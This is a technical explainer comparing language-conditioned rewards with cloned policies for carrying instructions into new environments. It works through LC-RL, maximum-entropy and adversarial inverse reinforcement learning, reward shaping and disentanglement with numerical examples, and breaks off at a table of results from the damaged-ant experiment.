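# Transferring language-conditioned rewards versus policies to new environments

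## Two ways to carry an instruction into a new environment

Instruction following is the problem of building an agent, such as a household robot, that carries out commands in ordinary language. A common way to train one is to pair commands with demonstrations. For example, a person or a program carries out "go to the fruit bowl" in several houses, and a learning algorithm receives the command and the recorded movements. Nobody can collect demonstrations in every house where a robot might be used, so what the algorithm learns has to work in houses that weren't in the training data.

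An agent can carry an instruction into a new environment by extracting either a policy or a reward function from it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the agent can apply it immediately in a house it has never entered. A reward function scores situations or actions but doesn't specify how to move about, so the agent must first work out which behaviour collects the highest total score in the new house. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) argues that the reward function transfers better, and tests this argument in simulated houses.

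### One command in one house

Fu and colleagues open with the example command "Go to the fruit bowl." Their simulated house is a grid of tiles. The state consists of the agent's tile, the direction it faces and, in tasks that involve moving an object, the object's location. Instead of the state, the agent receives an observation, which consists of the command and four small images of its surroundings, one for each compass direction. Its four actions are stepping forward one tile, turning left, turning right and interacting with an object. The dynamics, written T(s′|s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Walls are part of the dynamics because they determine what a step forward does.

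Fu and colleagues point out that a valid reward function for this command could simply be a fruit bowl detector running on the agent's own view. A policy takes longer to specify because it has to supply an action for the hallway, the bedroom door and the far side of the sofa, and the right action in each place depends on where the kitchen is.

States, actions, dynamics and reward, together with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, form a Markov decision process (MDP). A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, and its total reward is

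r(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ).

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Reinforcement learning finds such a policy from a reward, usually by trial and error. Both the reward and the policy can take the instruction as an extra input, so that one network serves many tasks. For example, a reward network that has scored tasks involving bowls should also be able to score progress toward a bed when the instruction is "go to the bed".

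### Learning a policy or a reward from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning. Each moment of a demonstration becomes a training example, with the observation and the command as the input and the expert's action as the label. The method needs no model of the house. Its usual weakness is compounding error. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* attribute this to supervised learning's assumption that situations come from the expert's distribution, which fails when the clone's own mistakes lead it elsewhere. For example, a clone that misses the turn into the kitchen is soon in a corridor where the expert never went, and has to guess what to do next.

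*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward function that best explains an expert's observed behaviour. Demonstrations alone do not determine that function, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. More plausible rewards cause more trouble for transfer. If the bowl stood on the kitchen table in every demonstration, rewards for bowls, tables and kitchens all fit the data, and they lead to different behaviour only in a house that keeps the bowl in the living room.

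Maximum-entropy IRL deals with part of this by assuming a particular kind of imperfect expert. Trajectories become exponentially more likely the higher their total reward:

p(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ)).

The name comes from the derivation. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the expert's average behaviour, such as the average time spent near a bowl. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) selects the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes the least beyond that match, and the resulting distribution has this exponential form.

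For example, suppose the agent earns 10 on reaching the bowl and γ = 0.99, the values that Fu and colleagues used to generate their demonstrations. A route of 12 steps is then worth 10 × 0.99¹² ≈ 8.86, and a detour of 20 steps about 8.18. The difference is 0.68, so the model makes the direct route exp(0.68), or about two, times as likely as the detour. Any single trajectory that never reaches the bowl earns nothing and is about 7,000 times less likely than the direct route. Doubling every reward squares these ratios, which describes an expert who strays less.

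This simple form suits a house in which each action has one certain result. Where chance plays a part, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the formula with a second factor, q(τ), the probability that the dynamics alone contribute to the trajectory:

p(τ) = q(τ) exp(r(τ)) / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Learning adjusts the reward to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. Because the total probability is fixed, making the demonstrations more likely makes other trajectories less likely, so the reward falls in places where it would lead the agent but the expert did not go. The all-zero reward now fits the demonstrations poorly, because it makes a walk to the bowl no more likely than any aimless walk of the same length through the same house.

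Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the causal version of this model the most popular formulation of IRL. In that version, the choice of an action can depend only on what has happened so far, which matters when outcomes are random. Fu and colleagues built their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), on the causal version.

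### The same command in two mazes

The LC-RL project page illustrates the intuition with a picture of two mazes and the command "go to the green star". Fu and colleagues write that the reward function is the same in both mazes, but a policy carried directly from one to the other would run into a wall.

A smaller example uses two mazes of three tiles by three, each with the agent starting at the bottom left and the star at the top right. In the first maze, the open route goes up the left side and then along the top, so a policy learned there outputs "up" in the left column and "right" in the top row. In the second, a wall stands directly above the starting tile, and the open route goes along the bottom and then up the right side. The old policy still outputs "up" at the start, so the agent hits the wall, stays where it is, and repeats the same move forever.

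The reward is 1 for stepping onto the star and 0 for anything else, in either maze. An exact planner can turn it into a new policy if it has the second maze's dynamics. One such planner, Q-iteration, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, meaning the total reward to expect after taking that action and acting as well as possible from then on. It updates all of them repeatedly by the rule

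Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. With γ = 0.9, the last step before the star gets the value 1, the step before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. At the starting tile, "right" gets 0.729. "Up" gets 0.656, because it wastes a move against the wall. The planner picks "right", and nobody had to demonstrate anything in the second maze.

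The example is a fair illustration, but it favors the reward too heavily to be good evidence. Its policy is a table that maps tiles to actions, so it cannot respond to walls. A policy network that takes images as input could, after training in many mazes, learn to turn away from walls and look around corners. How well it would do this in an unfamiliar building has to be tested. The example also makes the reward easy to transfer, because a green star looks the same in both mazes, whereas a fruit bowl in a new house may have a different shape and be half hidden behind a kettle.

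Despite these objections, rewards still have an advantage because they separate interpreting the command from finding the way. A policy has to do both at once, and Fu and colleagues observe that the whole system fails if either ability does not generalize. With a reward, only the interpretation has to carry over from training, since the agent finds the way afresh. This advantage depends on the kind of command. Fu and colleagues deliberately left out instructions such as "turn left, walk down the hallway" because those state the actions outright and leave no planning to do.

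### What changes, and what the agent can do about it

"New environment" covers several situations. The mildest is a new instruction in a known house. For example, an agent that has practised moving the cup to the bed and the pan to the living room must now take the cup to the living room. The layout and images are familiar, so the main difficulty for both a policy and a reward is the new combination of words, though the policy must also produce a route that no demonstration contained.

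A new house changes the layout, the images and the set of states, so some rewards cannot transfer. For example, a score attached to tile (4, 7) is meaningless in a house where that tile is a cupboard. Fu and colleagues therefore made their reward a function of the observation instead of the underlying state. They ran separate tests on one set of new tasks in the training houses and another set in houses that the training data did not include.

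The dynamics can also change while the rooms stay the same, as when the wheels slip on a new carpet or someone locks a door. Arora and Doshi repeat Stuart Russell's argument that even a slight change in dynamics, such as noisier transitions, leaves the reward as good as before but is likely to make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise the policy.

Both halves of that argument need a qualification. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) derives conditions under which a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal after the dynamics change. In practice, the dynamics must remain very similar in the states that matter, so a policy may still work on a slightly slippery carpet but probably not if a door on its main route is locked. Russell's point holds for the true reward, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse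 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, a reward inferred from behaviour is not guaranteed to transfer to different dynamics.

Once in the new environment, the agent can use what it learned in three ways, and their costs differ a good deal.

Applying the policy takes the least work in a new environment. At each step, the network takes in the observation and the command and outputs an action. The agent needs no map and no practice before it attempts the task.

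Planning with the reward means running an algorithm such as Q-iteration before the agent moves. This requires no trial and error, but the planner needs the dynamics of the whole house and a reward for every state. If the reward network works on images, a floor plan is not enough, and someone must supply the view from every tile. Fu and colleagues state that Q-iteration's running time rises with the cube of the number of states, although in their houses evaluating the reward network took more computation.

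An agent without a map can still learn by trial and error, with the reward network scoring each situation it meets. Fu and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN) for this, a neural network that estimates the same Q values from the agent's own experience. The agent has to make many attempts in the new house, most of them bad at first. If the only large reward is beside the fruit bowl, an agent that starts by moving at random may take a long time to find it. These attempts use computing time in simulation, but in a real kitchen they take hours and may break dishes.

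| Use in the new house | Map | Practice in the house | What must generalize from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the policy | None | None | Recognizing the goal and finding the way |
| Plan with the reward | Full dynamics, and an observation for every state | None | Recognizing the goal |
| Learn by trial and error with the reward | None | Many attempts | Recognizing the goal |

The comparison between a cloned policy and a reward used with an exact planner is therefore uneven in one respect, because only the planner has a map of the new house.

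### From Ng and Russell to language

The idea that rewards transfer well is as old as inverse reinforcement learning. Russell posed the problem in 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Ng and Russell described the reward function, as opposed to the policy, as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Jordan Alexander's 2018 introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient). This was a reason to study the problem, but their experiments tested whether their algorithms could recover rewards in simple problems, not whether a recovered reward works in a new environment.

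Language entered later, with *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014), which proposed a model in which every task is a reward function and a program learns the meanings of individual words from demonstrations. They tested it on commands gathered in a user study. The following year, in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, they criticized earlier systems for translating a command into a sequence of robot actions, which often fits only one situation. They reported that their own model carried commands into new environments, and even to a robot with a different set of actions from the one used in training. A directly transferred policy could not control the second robot, because it outputs actions that robot does not have.

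However, the method depended on logical expressions supplied by a designer, such as one that is true when a certain object is in a certain room. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, another paper on robot commands, describes the method as machine translation from English into propositional logic, with the logical expressions also serving as reward functions. The program learns which expression a command refers to, but not what a room looks like. Fu and colleagues call this class of rewards "extensively hand-designed". The hand design removes most of the difficulty of recognizing the goal in a new house, because "the bowl is in the kitchen" means the same in every building, as long as something outside the learned model can determine whether it is true. Fu and colleagues instead trained a neural network to compute the reward from images and words, so their system could fail to recognize the goal.

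They claimed that language-conditioned rewards transfer better to new environments than language-conditioned policies do. They allowed one exception: a policy may be the better choice when time or safety concerns prevent the agent from running reinforcement learning in the new environment.

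## Training an instruction-conditioned reward in mapped houses

Fu and colleagues train their reward network in houses with complete maps. LC-RL computes how an agent would behave if the current reward were correct, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward to shrink the difference. For example, the reward for views of the kitchen goes up if the expert enters the kitchen more often than the agent would, and down if the expert enters it less often.

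The cycle predates LC-RL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used it to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with a reward that was a weighted sum of road features such as speed and number of lanes. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and tested it on small artificial benchmarks. LC-RL adds the instruction as an input and trains a single network on images from many houses.

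### One round of training

Each task is an MDP of its own, with one house, one goal and one instruction, and Fu and colleagues supply 10 demonstrations for it. The demonstrations come from a program that computes the optimal policy for the true goal, with a limit of 30 steps per attempt. A round of training has four steps:

1. Sample a task, together with its instruction and demonstrations.
2. Compute the optimal policy for the current reward in that house.
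3. Compute how often this policy visits each state and takes each action there.
4. Change the weights of the reward network so that these visits move closer to the expert's.

For the second step, Fu and colleagues use Q-iteration. The maximum-entropy model assumes an expert who sometimes takes the second-best action, so it calls for a softer version than the one that solved the maze with the green star. Gleave and Toyer give the equations:

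Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first sum runs over the possible next states and the second over the actions. V(s), the value of a state, replaces the maximum. It nearly equals the best action's Q value when that action is far better than the others, and when two actions are equally good, it exceeds their Q value by log 2, or about 0.69. The probability that the policy π chooses an action grows exponentially with that action's Q value.

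The third step uses the forward algorithm, which starts with all the probability on the agent's starting state and moves it through the house one time step at a time:

Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) π(a|s) T(s′|s, a)

Dₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t, and the sum runs over all states and actions that could lead to s′. The model's visits ρᴹ(s, a) are the sum over time of γᵗDₜ(s)π(a|s), where γᵗ is the discount. The forward algorithm merges all routes that reach the same state at the same time, so it needs only one pass over the states per time step. Listing every route instead would mean going through 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) action sequences for four actions over 30 steps.

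The last step changes the reward:

θ ← θ + α Σ [ρᴱ(s, a) − ρᴹ(s, a)] ∇r(o(s), a, L)

Here θ denotes the reward network's weights, α the step size, and ρᴱ(s, a) the expert's visits, counted from the demonstrations. The observation o(s) is the set of images the agent receives in state s, and L is the instruction. The gradient ∇r lists how much the network's output would change if each weight increased slightly. The sum runs over every state and action in the house.

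Training is meant to increase the log-probability of the demonstrations, and the slope of that log-probability is the difference between the expert's visits and the model's. Gleave and Toyer show that, apart from a constant, the log-probability equals the average total reward of the demonstrations minus V(s₀), the value of the starting state. Raising a state's reward increases the first term in proportion to the expert's visits there. It also increases V(s₀) in proportion to the model's visits, because the computed agent could collect that reward too. The two effects cancel when the visits match, and learning stops.

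### A choice between kitchen and bathroom

Suppose an agent in a hallway can enter either the kitchen or the bathroom, and the task ends when it enters one. The instruction is "go to the kitchen", and every demonstration ends in the kitchen. For now, the reward is two adjustable numbers, one per room, both starting at 0.

Both actions have a Q value of 0, so V is 0.69 and each action has probability exp(0 − 0.69) = 0.5. The expert's visits are 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the bathroom, and the model's are 0.5 and 0.5. The gradient is therefore +0.5 for the kitchen and −0.5 for the bathroom. A step of size 1 sets the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, and the kitchen's new probability is

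exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.61) = 0.73.

In the second round the gradient shrinks to ±0.27, because the model already goes to the kitchen with probability 0.73. The rewards become 0.77 and −0.77, which raises that probability to 0.82. A third round raises it to 0.87.

If the demonstrations are perfectly consistent, the updates never stop, because the kitchen's probability reaches 1 only if the gap between the rewards is infinite. If one demonstration in ten had ended in the bathroom, the updates would stop at a probability of 0.9, where the gap is log 9, or about 2.2. The size of a learned reward therefore depends on how consistent the demonstrations are and how long training ran, and doesn't measure how much the expert cares about reaching the kitchen.

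A second task in the same hallway, "go to the bathroom", has its own demonstrations. A reward that took only the images as input would get +0.5 for the kitchen from the first task and −0.5 from the second, so its value for the kitchen would stay at 0. Only a reward that responds to the words can explain both sets of demonstrations. LC-RL therefore learns what "kitchen" means without anyone labelling a kitchen or writing down a reward.

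In LC-RL a network outputs the rewards, so an update can't change the score of one room alone. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe how the program treats the difference in visits as an error signal at the network's output and backpropagates it to find the change for each weight. Those weights also determine the scores of every other image. Raising the score of a kitchen with a stove and a refrigerator therefore raises the score of similar kitchens in other houses, which is the generalization LC-RL needs. It may also raise the score of a garage with a refrigerator. Training lowers that score again if, in some task, the computed agent goes to the garage and the expert doesn't.

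### Why only training needs the map

The second and third steps of the cycle require the dynamics T(s′|s, a). Q-iteration uses them to predict where an action leads, and the forward algorithm uses them to move probability from one state to the next. The reward network doesn't use the dynamics. It takes four images and an instruction and outputs a number, so an agent can score its surroundings in a building that nobody has mapped.

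Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a laboratory and using the resulting reward elsewhere, and argue that people can easily map many of the places where a robot might train. The argument is reasonable, but the map of a training house must include the views as well as the floor plan. LC-RL needs images even from corners the expert never entered, because the computed agent may go there and the update must then lower the score. A simulator can supply these images without extra work.

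One network can work in all the training houses only because it scores observations instead of states. A state from one house has no meaning in another layout. Fu and colleagues therefore require all tasks to share an observation format and the same four actions, though the layouts may differ. Ziebart and colleagues used the same idea within one city. Their reward used features of road segments instead of the segments' identities, so one set of weights worked for trips to different destinations.

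Fu and colleagues include the instruction in the observation and keep it fixed until the attempt ends, so the update doesn't have to change to handle language. In each round, the program samples one of about a thousand tasks instead of solving all of them before every step.

The drawback of using observations is that two states that look the same must get the same score. For example, a living room looks the same whether the cup is in the kitchen or the bathroom. This does little harm for "move the cup to the bed", as long as the cup is visible once the agent has put it down.

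### The network

Instead of photographs, the network receives images of 32 by 24 pixels in which the simulator has labelled each pixel by what it shows, using 61 classes. The network therefore has to learn which classes matter for which words, but not how to recognize a bowl by its shape and colour. This makes the task much easier, and any claim about transfer to new houses depends on these labels.

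The instruction is a sequence of word symbols with no built-in meaning. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the words one at a time, keeping a running summary, and turns the sequence into 32 numbers.

The same convolutional network processes each of the four views. It slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. LC-RL uses 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and then 32 filters of 3 by 3. Global max pooling keeps only the strongest response of each of the 32 filters, wherever in the view it occurred. LC-RL adds the results from the four views, multiplies each of the 32 sums by the corresponding number from the instruction, and passes the products through a small fully connected network that outputs the reward.

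The multiplication lets the instruction switch image features on and off. Suppose one feature responds to bowls and another to beds, and a view gives them values of 0.9 and 0.6. If "go to the fruit bowl" produces 1 and 0 in the same two positions, the products are 0.9 and 0, so the bed has no effect on the score. Learned features rarely separate objects this cleanly. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains for this kind of selection directly. A large language model marks the parts of the state that are irrelevant to an instruction, and training penalizes the reward for depending on them.

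Pooling discards where in a view an object appears, and adding the views discards the direction it lies in. A reward for reaching a bowl can be computed without this information, but a policy needs it to choose between turning left and right. Fu and colleagues gave the cloned policy in their comparison the same image network, with extra inputs only for the agent's heading and whether it was holding the object. The clone's inputs therefore didn't directly indicate which side the bowl was on. This handicap comes from the network's design and is little evidence about cloning in general.

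The equations allow the reward to depend on the action, but the network does not take the action as input, so in practice the reward depends only on the state.

Fu and colleagues chose the architecture by comparing variants, with three training runs each. With global pooling and multiplication, the learned rewards led to success on 67.3 percent of training tasks and 49.7 percent of new tasks in the same houses. Replacing pooling with a fully connected layer lowered these rates to 53.1 and 38.4 percent. A fully connected layer has separate weights for every position in the image, so what it learns about a bowl on the left of a view doesn't carry over to a bowl on the right.

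Pooling improved the reward about equally everywhere, including on the new tasks. Both networks succeeded on the new tasks at a little under three quarters of their training rate, so pooling did not reduce the proportion of success lost in transfer.

The way of combining image and instruction mattered less. With pooling, joining the two lists of numbers end to end instead of multiplying them gave 65.8 percent on training tasks. The best version of FiLM, a technique in which the instruction rescales and shifts the image features, came within a percentage point of the chosen design, at 67.0 percent on training tasks and 49.1 percent on new tasks. Using larger images, of 64 by 64 pixels, raised the results to 70.6 and 51.1 percent, but Fu and colleagues considered the gain too small to justify the extra computation. Their comparison of architectures included results on the new tasks, so the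 chosen design's score on those tasks may be slightly too high. The comparison did not include results from unseen houses.

### Saving computation on repeated views

Step four, the slowest part of each round, requires the network's output and its derivatives for every state and action in the house. Many of those evaluations are identical. In a task that involves moving a cup, it can be in either of two places or in the agent's hand, which triples the number of states. The agent's heading multiplies that number by four, although the four views come from fixed compass directions and don't change when the agent turns. So up to 12 states may share one set of images.

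Fu and colleagues store the reward and its derivative for each distinct observation and reuse them. This introduces no error, because states with the same images and instruction have the same reward and derivative. They report that reuse made the reward computation 10 to 100 times faster, depending on the house.

### What the exact inner loop rules out

Caching doesn't reduce the number of states the planner must go through each round. A hypothetical house of 200 tiles has 200 × 4 × 3 = 2,400 states in a task with one movable object. Halving the tile width raises this to 9,600, and a second object with the same three possible situations would triple that. For this reason, Fu and colleagues limited each task to one object and two locations.

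Planning is harder when movement is continuous. If a state has d dimensions and the planner cuts each into cells of width h, the number of states grows as h⁻ᵈ (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). A robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million states, even ignoring how fast the joints move. The planner also needs the transition probabilities, which, according to the same notes, are rarely available outside textbook problems.

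Inverse reinforcement learning is sometimes feasible even with a large number of states. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 states, although they saved time by comparing each driver's route only with a smaller set of reasonably good ones. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports training with hundreds of millions of states by compressing the road graph, splitting the work by region and limiting the number of steps covered by the more compute-intensive part of the planner. Road networks make this easier because each segment leads to only a few others and the map already exists, whereas a robot handling unfamiliar dishes has no such map.

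Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with samples. Their program runs a policy, records the trajectories, and weights each one by exp(total reward) divided by the policy's probability of producing it. In the hallway example, suppose the rewards are now 0.5 for the kitchen and −0.5 for the bathroom, but the ten available samples come from the old fifty-fifty policy, five in each room. Each kitchen sample gets a weight of 1.65 / 0.5 = 3.30, and each bathroom sample gets 0.61 / 0.5 = 1.21. The kitchen's share of the total weight is 0.73, the same as in the exact calculation, and no planner was needed.

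Weights can't make up for samples that are missing altogether. In a big house, a policy that moves at random may never reach the kitchen. Finn and colleagues deal with this by improving the sampling policy after each change of the reward, so that it increasingly goes where the current reward is high. The policy never has to be optimal. They used the method to teach a real robot to place a dish in a rack.

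Adversarial methods turn the comparison of visits into a contest between a classifier and a policy. In Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the classifier estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

The function f serves as the reward, and π is the policy's probability of taking the action. If the policy enters the two rooms equally often and the expert always enters the kitchen, the best classifier outputs 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for the kitchen and 0 for the bathroom. The policy is then trained to act more like the expert, so it enters the kitchen more often, and the classifier is updated. When the policy and the expert behave alike, the best classifier outputs 0.5 for every action they take. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language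 Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) extended this approach to language by training a policy and a reward together, both of which take the instruction as an input.

These substitutes remove the map from training but have their own problems. Gleave and Toyer point out that the sampled method is well founded only where every action has one certain result, and that many of the adversarial method's guarantees depend on the same condition. In their example, an agent can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a penalty of 100. The simple formula treats the agent as able to avoid the penalty by giving up a fixed log 2 of reward, so it can predict that a sensible agent takes the shortcut.

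A policy that learns by trial and error inside the loop can also fail to learn. When Fu and colleagues ran AGILE, an adversarial method for learning from instructions, with a DQN as its policy learner, it solved only the simpler navigation tasks. A related adversarial method that used an exact planner did about as well as LC-RL in the training houses, so the exact planner accounts for much of LC-RL's success there. AGILE's poor results therefore don't show that adversarial rewards are useless when the planning is good.

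Researchers are still looking for ways to avoid the inner loop. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how the optimal policy would shift when the reward changes, instead of solving the whole problem again. It compares this method with a simpler one on two small control problems. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) fits a model of the expert's policy once and recovers the reward from it, using the gradient of the expert's log-probability with respect to the action. That gradient exists for continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, but not for an agent that can only step forward, turn left, turn right or interact.

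## Choosing what the reward may depend on

Many different rewards can make the computed agent behave like the expert, and the reward function's inputs partly determine which one LC-RL finds. A designer can let the function score a state, a state and an action, or a transition from one state to the next. This choice makes little difference in the training house, because every reward that perfectly fits the demonstrations produces the same behaviour there. But it can determine whether the reward is more useful than a copied policy in a new house.

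### A reward that only repeats the policy

Suppose the reward may depend on the state and the action in any way at all. Let πᴱ(a|s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and consider the reward

r(s, a) = log πᴱ(a|s).

The soft version of Q-iteration shows what an agent does with this reward. It describes entropy-regularized control at temperature 1, in which the agent receives, on top of the reward, a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice at each step. Suppose that the value V is 0 in every state. Then

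Q(s, a) = log πᴱ(a|s) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) × 0 = log πᴱ(a|s)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) = log Σ πᴱ(a|s) = log 1 = 0

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) = πᴱ(a|s)

The second line confirms the supposition, and the equations have no other solution when γ is below 1. The agent reproduces the expert exactly, so no reward can explain the expert's behaviour better.

The dynamics T occur only in the term that is multiplied by zero, so the three lines give the same result with the dynamics of any other house, and reoptimization returns πᴱ again. The agent has planned over a whole house to get the policy that cloning would have supplied directly. The derivation assumes that the expert gives every action nonzero probability, because the logarithm of 0 is not finite. A planner without the entropy bonus would not return exactly πᴱ, but this reward would still favor what the expert usually did.

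Adversarial training can produce this reward. In the method of Fu, Luo and Levine, the classifier's output exp f / (exp f + π) is 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert. Then exp f equals πᴱ, so f is log πᴱ. They note that this is also the advantage, Q − V, which measures how an action compares with the overall value of the state. The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, but they call it "heavily entangled" because it scores each action by what was optimal there.

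### Two doors that change places

In the example of the hallway with a kitchen and a bathroom, the instruction is "go to the kitchen". In the training house, the right-hand door leads to the kitchen, and the expert takes it nine times in ten. In the new house, the hallway looks the same, but the kitchen is behind the left-hand door. The task ends when the agent enters a room, and rewards are not discounted, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

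A reward on states and actions can fit the demonstrations by assigning log 0.9 (about −0.11) to going right and log 0.1 (about −2.30) to going left. These values don't depend on where the doors lead, so the planner computes the same two numbers in the new house. The agent therefore goes right nine times in ten, which takes it to the bathroom.

A state-only reward depends on where the agent is or what it sees, not on its action. It can fit the same demonstrations by assigning log 9 (about 2.20) to being in the kitchen and 0 to being anywhere else. In the training house, the probability of going right is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, so the two rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. In the new house, the left-hand door leads to the kitchen, so an agent that plans with this reward goes left nine times in ten.

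The example depends on the two hallways looking alike. If the kitchen door were open and the stove visible, a network that takes images and actions could learn to reward steps toward the stove, which would send the agent the right way in both houses. A cloned policy could also learn from the same images to move toward the stove. An action-dependent reward may therefore transfer well, but nothing in the training makes it transfer better than the policy.

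### Potential-based shaping

The two rewards in the hallway differ by potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to the reward:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, each later state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided the potential is zero after the task ends. This changes the return of every trajectory from the same starting state by the same amount, so the best trajectory stays the best. Fu, Luo and Levine rely on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

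Let the potential of each state be its value under the state-only reward. The kitchen has value log 9, the bathroom 0, and the hallway log(9 + 1) = log 10. In the hallway, the shaped reward is log 9 − log 10 = log 0.9 for going right and 0 − log 10 = log 0.1 for going left. These are the action-dependent rewards from the example.

Shaping does no harm if the program computes it from the room the agent enters. Going left in the new house then earns log 9 − log 10 = log 0.9, and the agent goes left. The harm comes from tying the result to an action. A network that takes only the state and the action learns log 0.9 for "right" because going right led to the kitchen in training, and it still gives "right" that score after the doors have been swapped.

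### When a state-only reward is enough

Fu, Luo and Levine call a reward disentangled with respect to a set of possible dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. The log-policy reward is not disentangled even when the set contains only the two houses with the swapped doors.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The true reward and the learned reward must both depend only on the state, the learned reward must produce the optimal policy in the training environment, and the training dynamics must satisfy a condition called decomposability. The learned reward r′ then equals the true reward r plus a constant.

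The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have Q values that differ only by some function f(s) of the state. Substituting this into the equation for Q gives

r′(s) − r(s) = γ Σ T(s′|s, a) f(s′) − f(s).

The left side doesn't contain the action, so the sum on the right must be the same for every action. If each action has only one possible result, f must have the same value in all the states that the agent can reach in one step from s. From the hallway, the agent can reach the kitchen or the bathroom, so f must be equal in those two rooms. Decomposability extends this to the whole environment. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states. Then f is constant everywhere, so the two rewards differ by a constant.

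When outcomes are random, equal averages do not guarantee that f is equal in every possible next state. Fu, Luo and Levine prove that their algorithm recovers the true reward in deterministic environments.

Decomposability can fail in an ordinary grid. If an agent on a chessboard floor must move to a neighbouring tile at every step, each step takes it to a tile of the other colour, so no chain of links joins black tiles to white ones. A learned reward could then be 2 too high on every black tile and 2 too low on every white one. Every endless route from a given tile collects these errors in the same alternating order, so they don't affect the agent's choices and can't be detected from the demonstrations. In a new house where the agent can stand still, it would stop on a black tile and collect the extra 2 at every step. Fu, Luo and Levine mention that decomposability holds if the agent can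 stay in place and can get from any state to any other. LC-RL's houses probably allow staying in place, because an agent that tries to interact when nothing is in reach should stay where it is.

They also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. This is too strong for rewards that may depend on the next state, because shaping that uses the agent's actual next state cancels along every trajectory, whatever the dynamics.

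The leftover constant is harmless only when all attempts last equally long. If the task ends in the kitchen, an extra reward of 1 per step encourages the agent to stay in the hallway. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) adopts a remedy from earlier work on imitation. Its method treats the time after a task ends as a separate state and learns a reward for it, whereas many implementations implicitly set that reward to zero.

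### Altered mazes and altered bodies

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the algorithm of Fu, Luo and Levine, puts shaping into the classifier explicitly:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward that the agent uses in a new environment, and h accounts for the shaping. In a deterministic environment with a state-only true reward, g converges to the true reward and h to the value function, each up to a constant. The designer can also let g depend on the action to test the effect of restricting it to the state.

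Fu, Luo and Levine first tried learning a state-only reward and an action-dependent reward in artificial environments with 16 states, four actions and random transitions, where only state 0 gave a reward. The state-only version recovered this reward, while the action-dependent version recovered a shaped advantage. When they replaced the transitions with new random ones, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, but the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

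In a second experiment, a point had to get around a wall in a small maze. The way around was on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards still rewarded the agent for taking its old route, which the wall now blocked. A policy learned with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a classifier without recovering a usable reward, had the same problem.

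The third test changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" demonstrated running forward, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. Optimizing the state-only reward produced a new gait, in which the ant turned to face forward and crawled with its hind legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the damaged ant used | Score |
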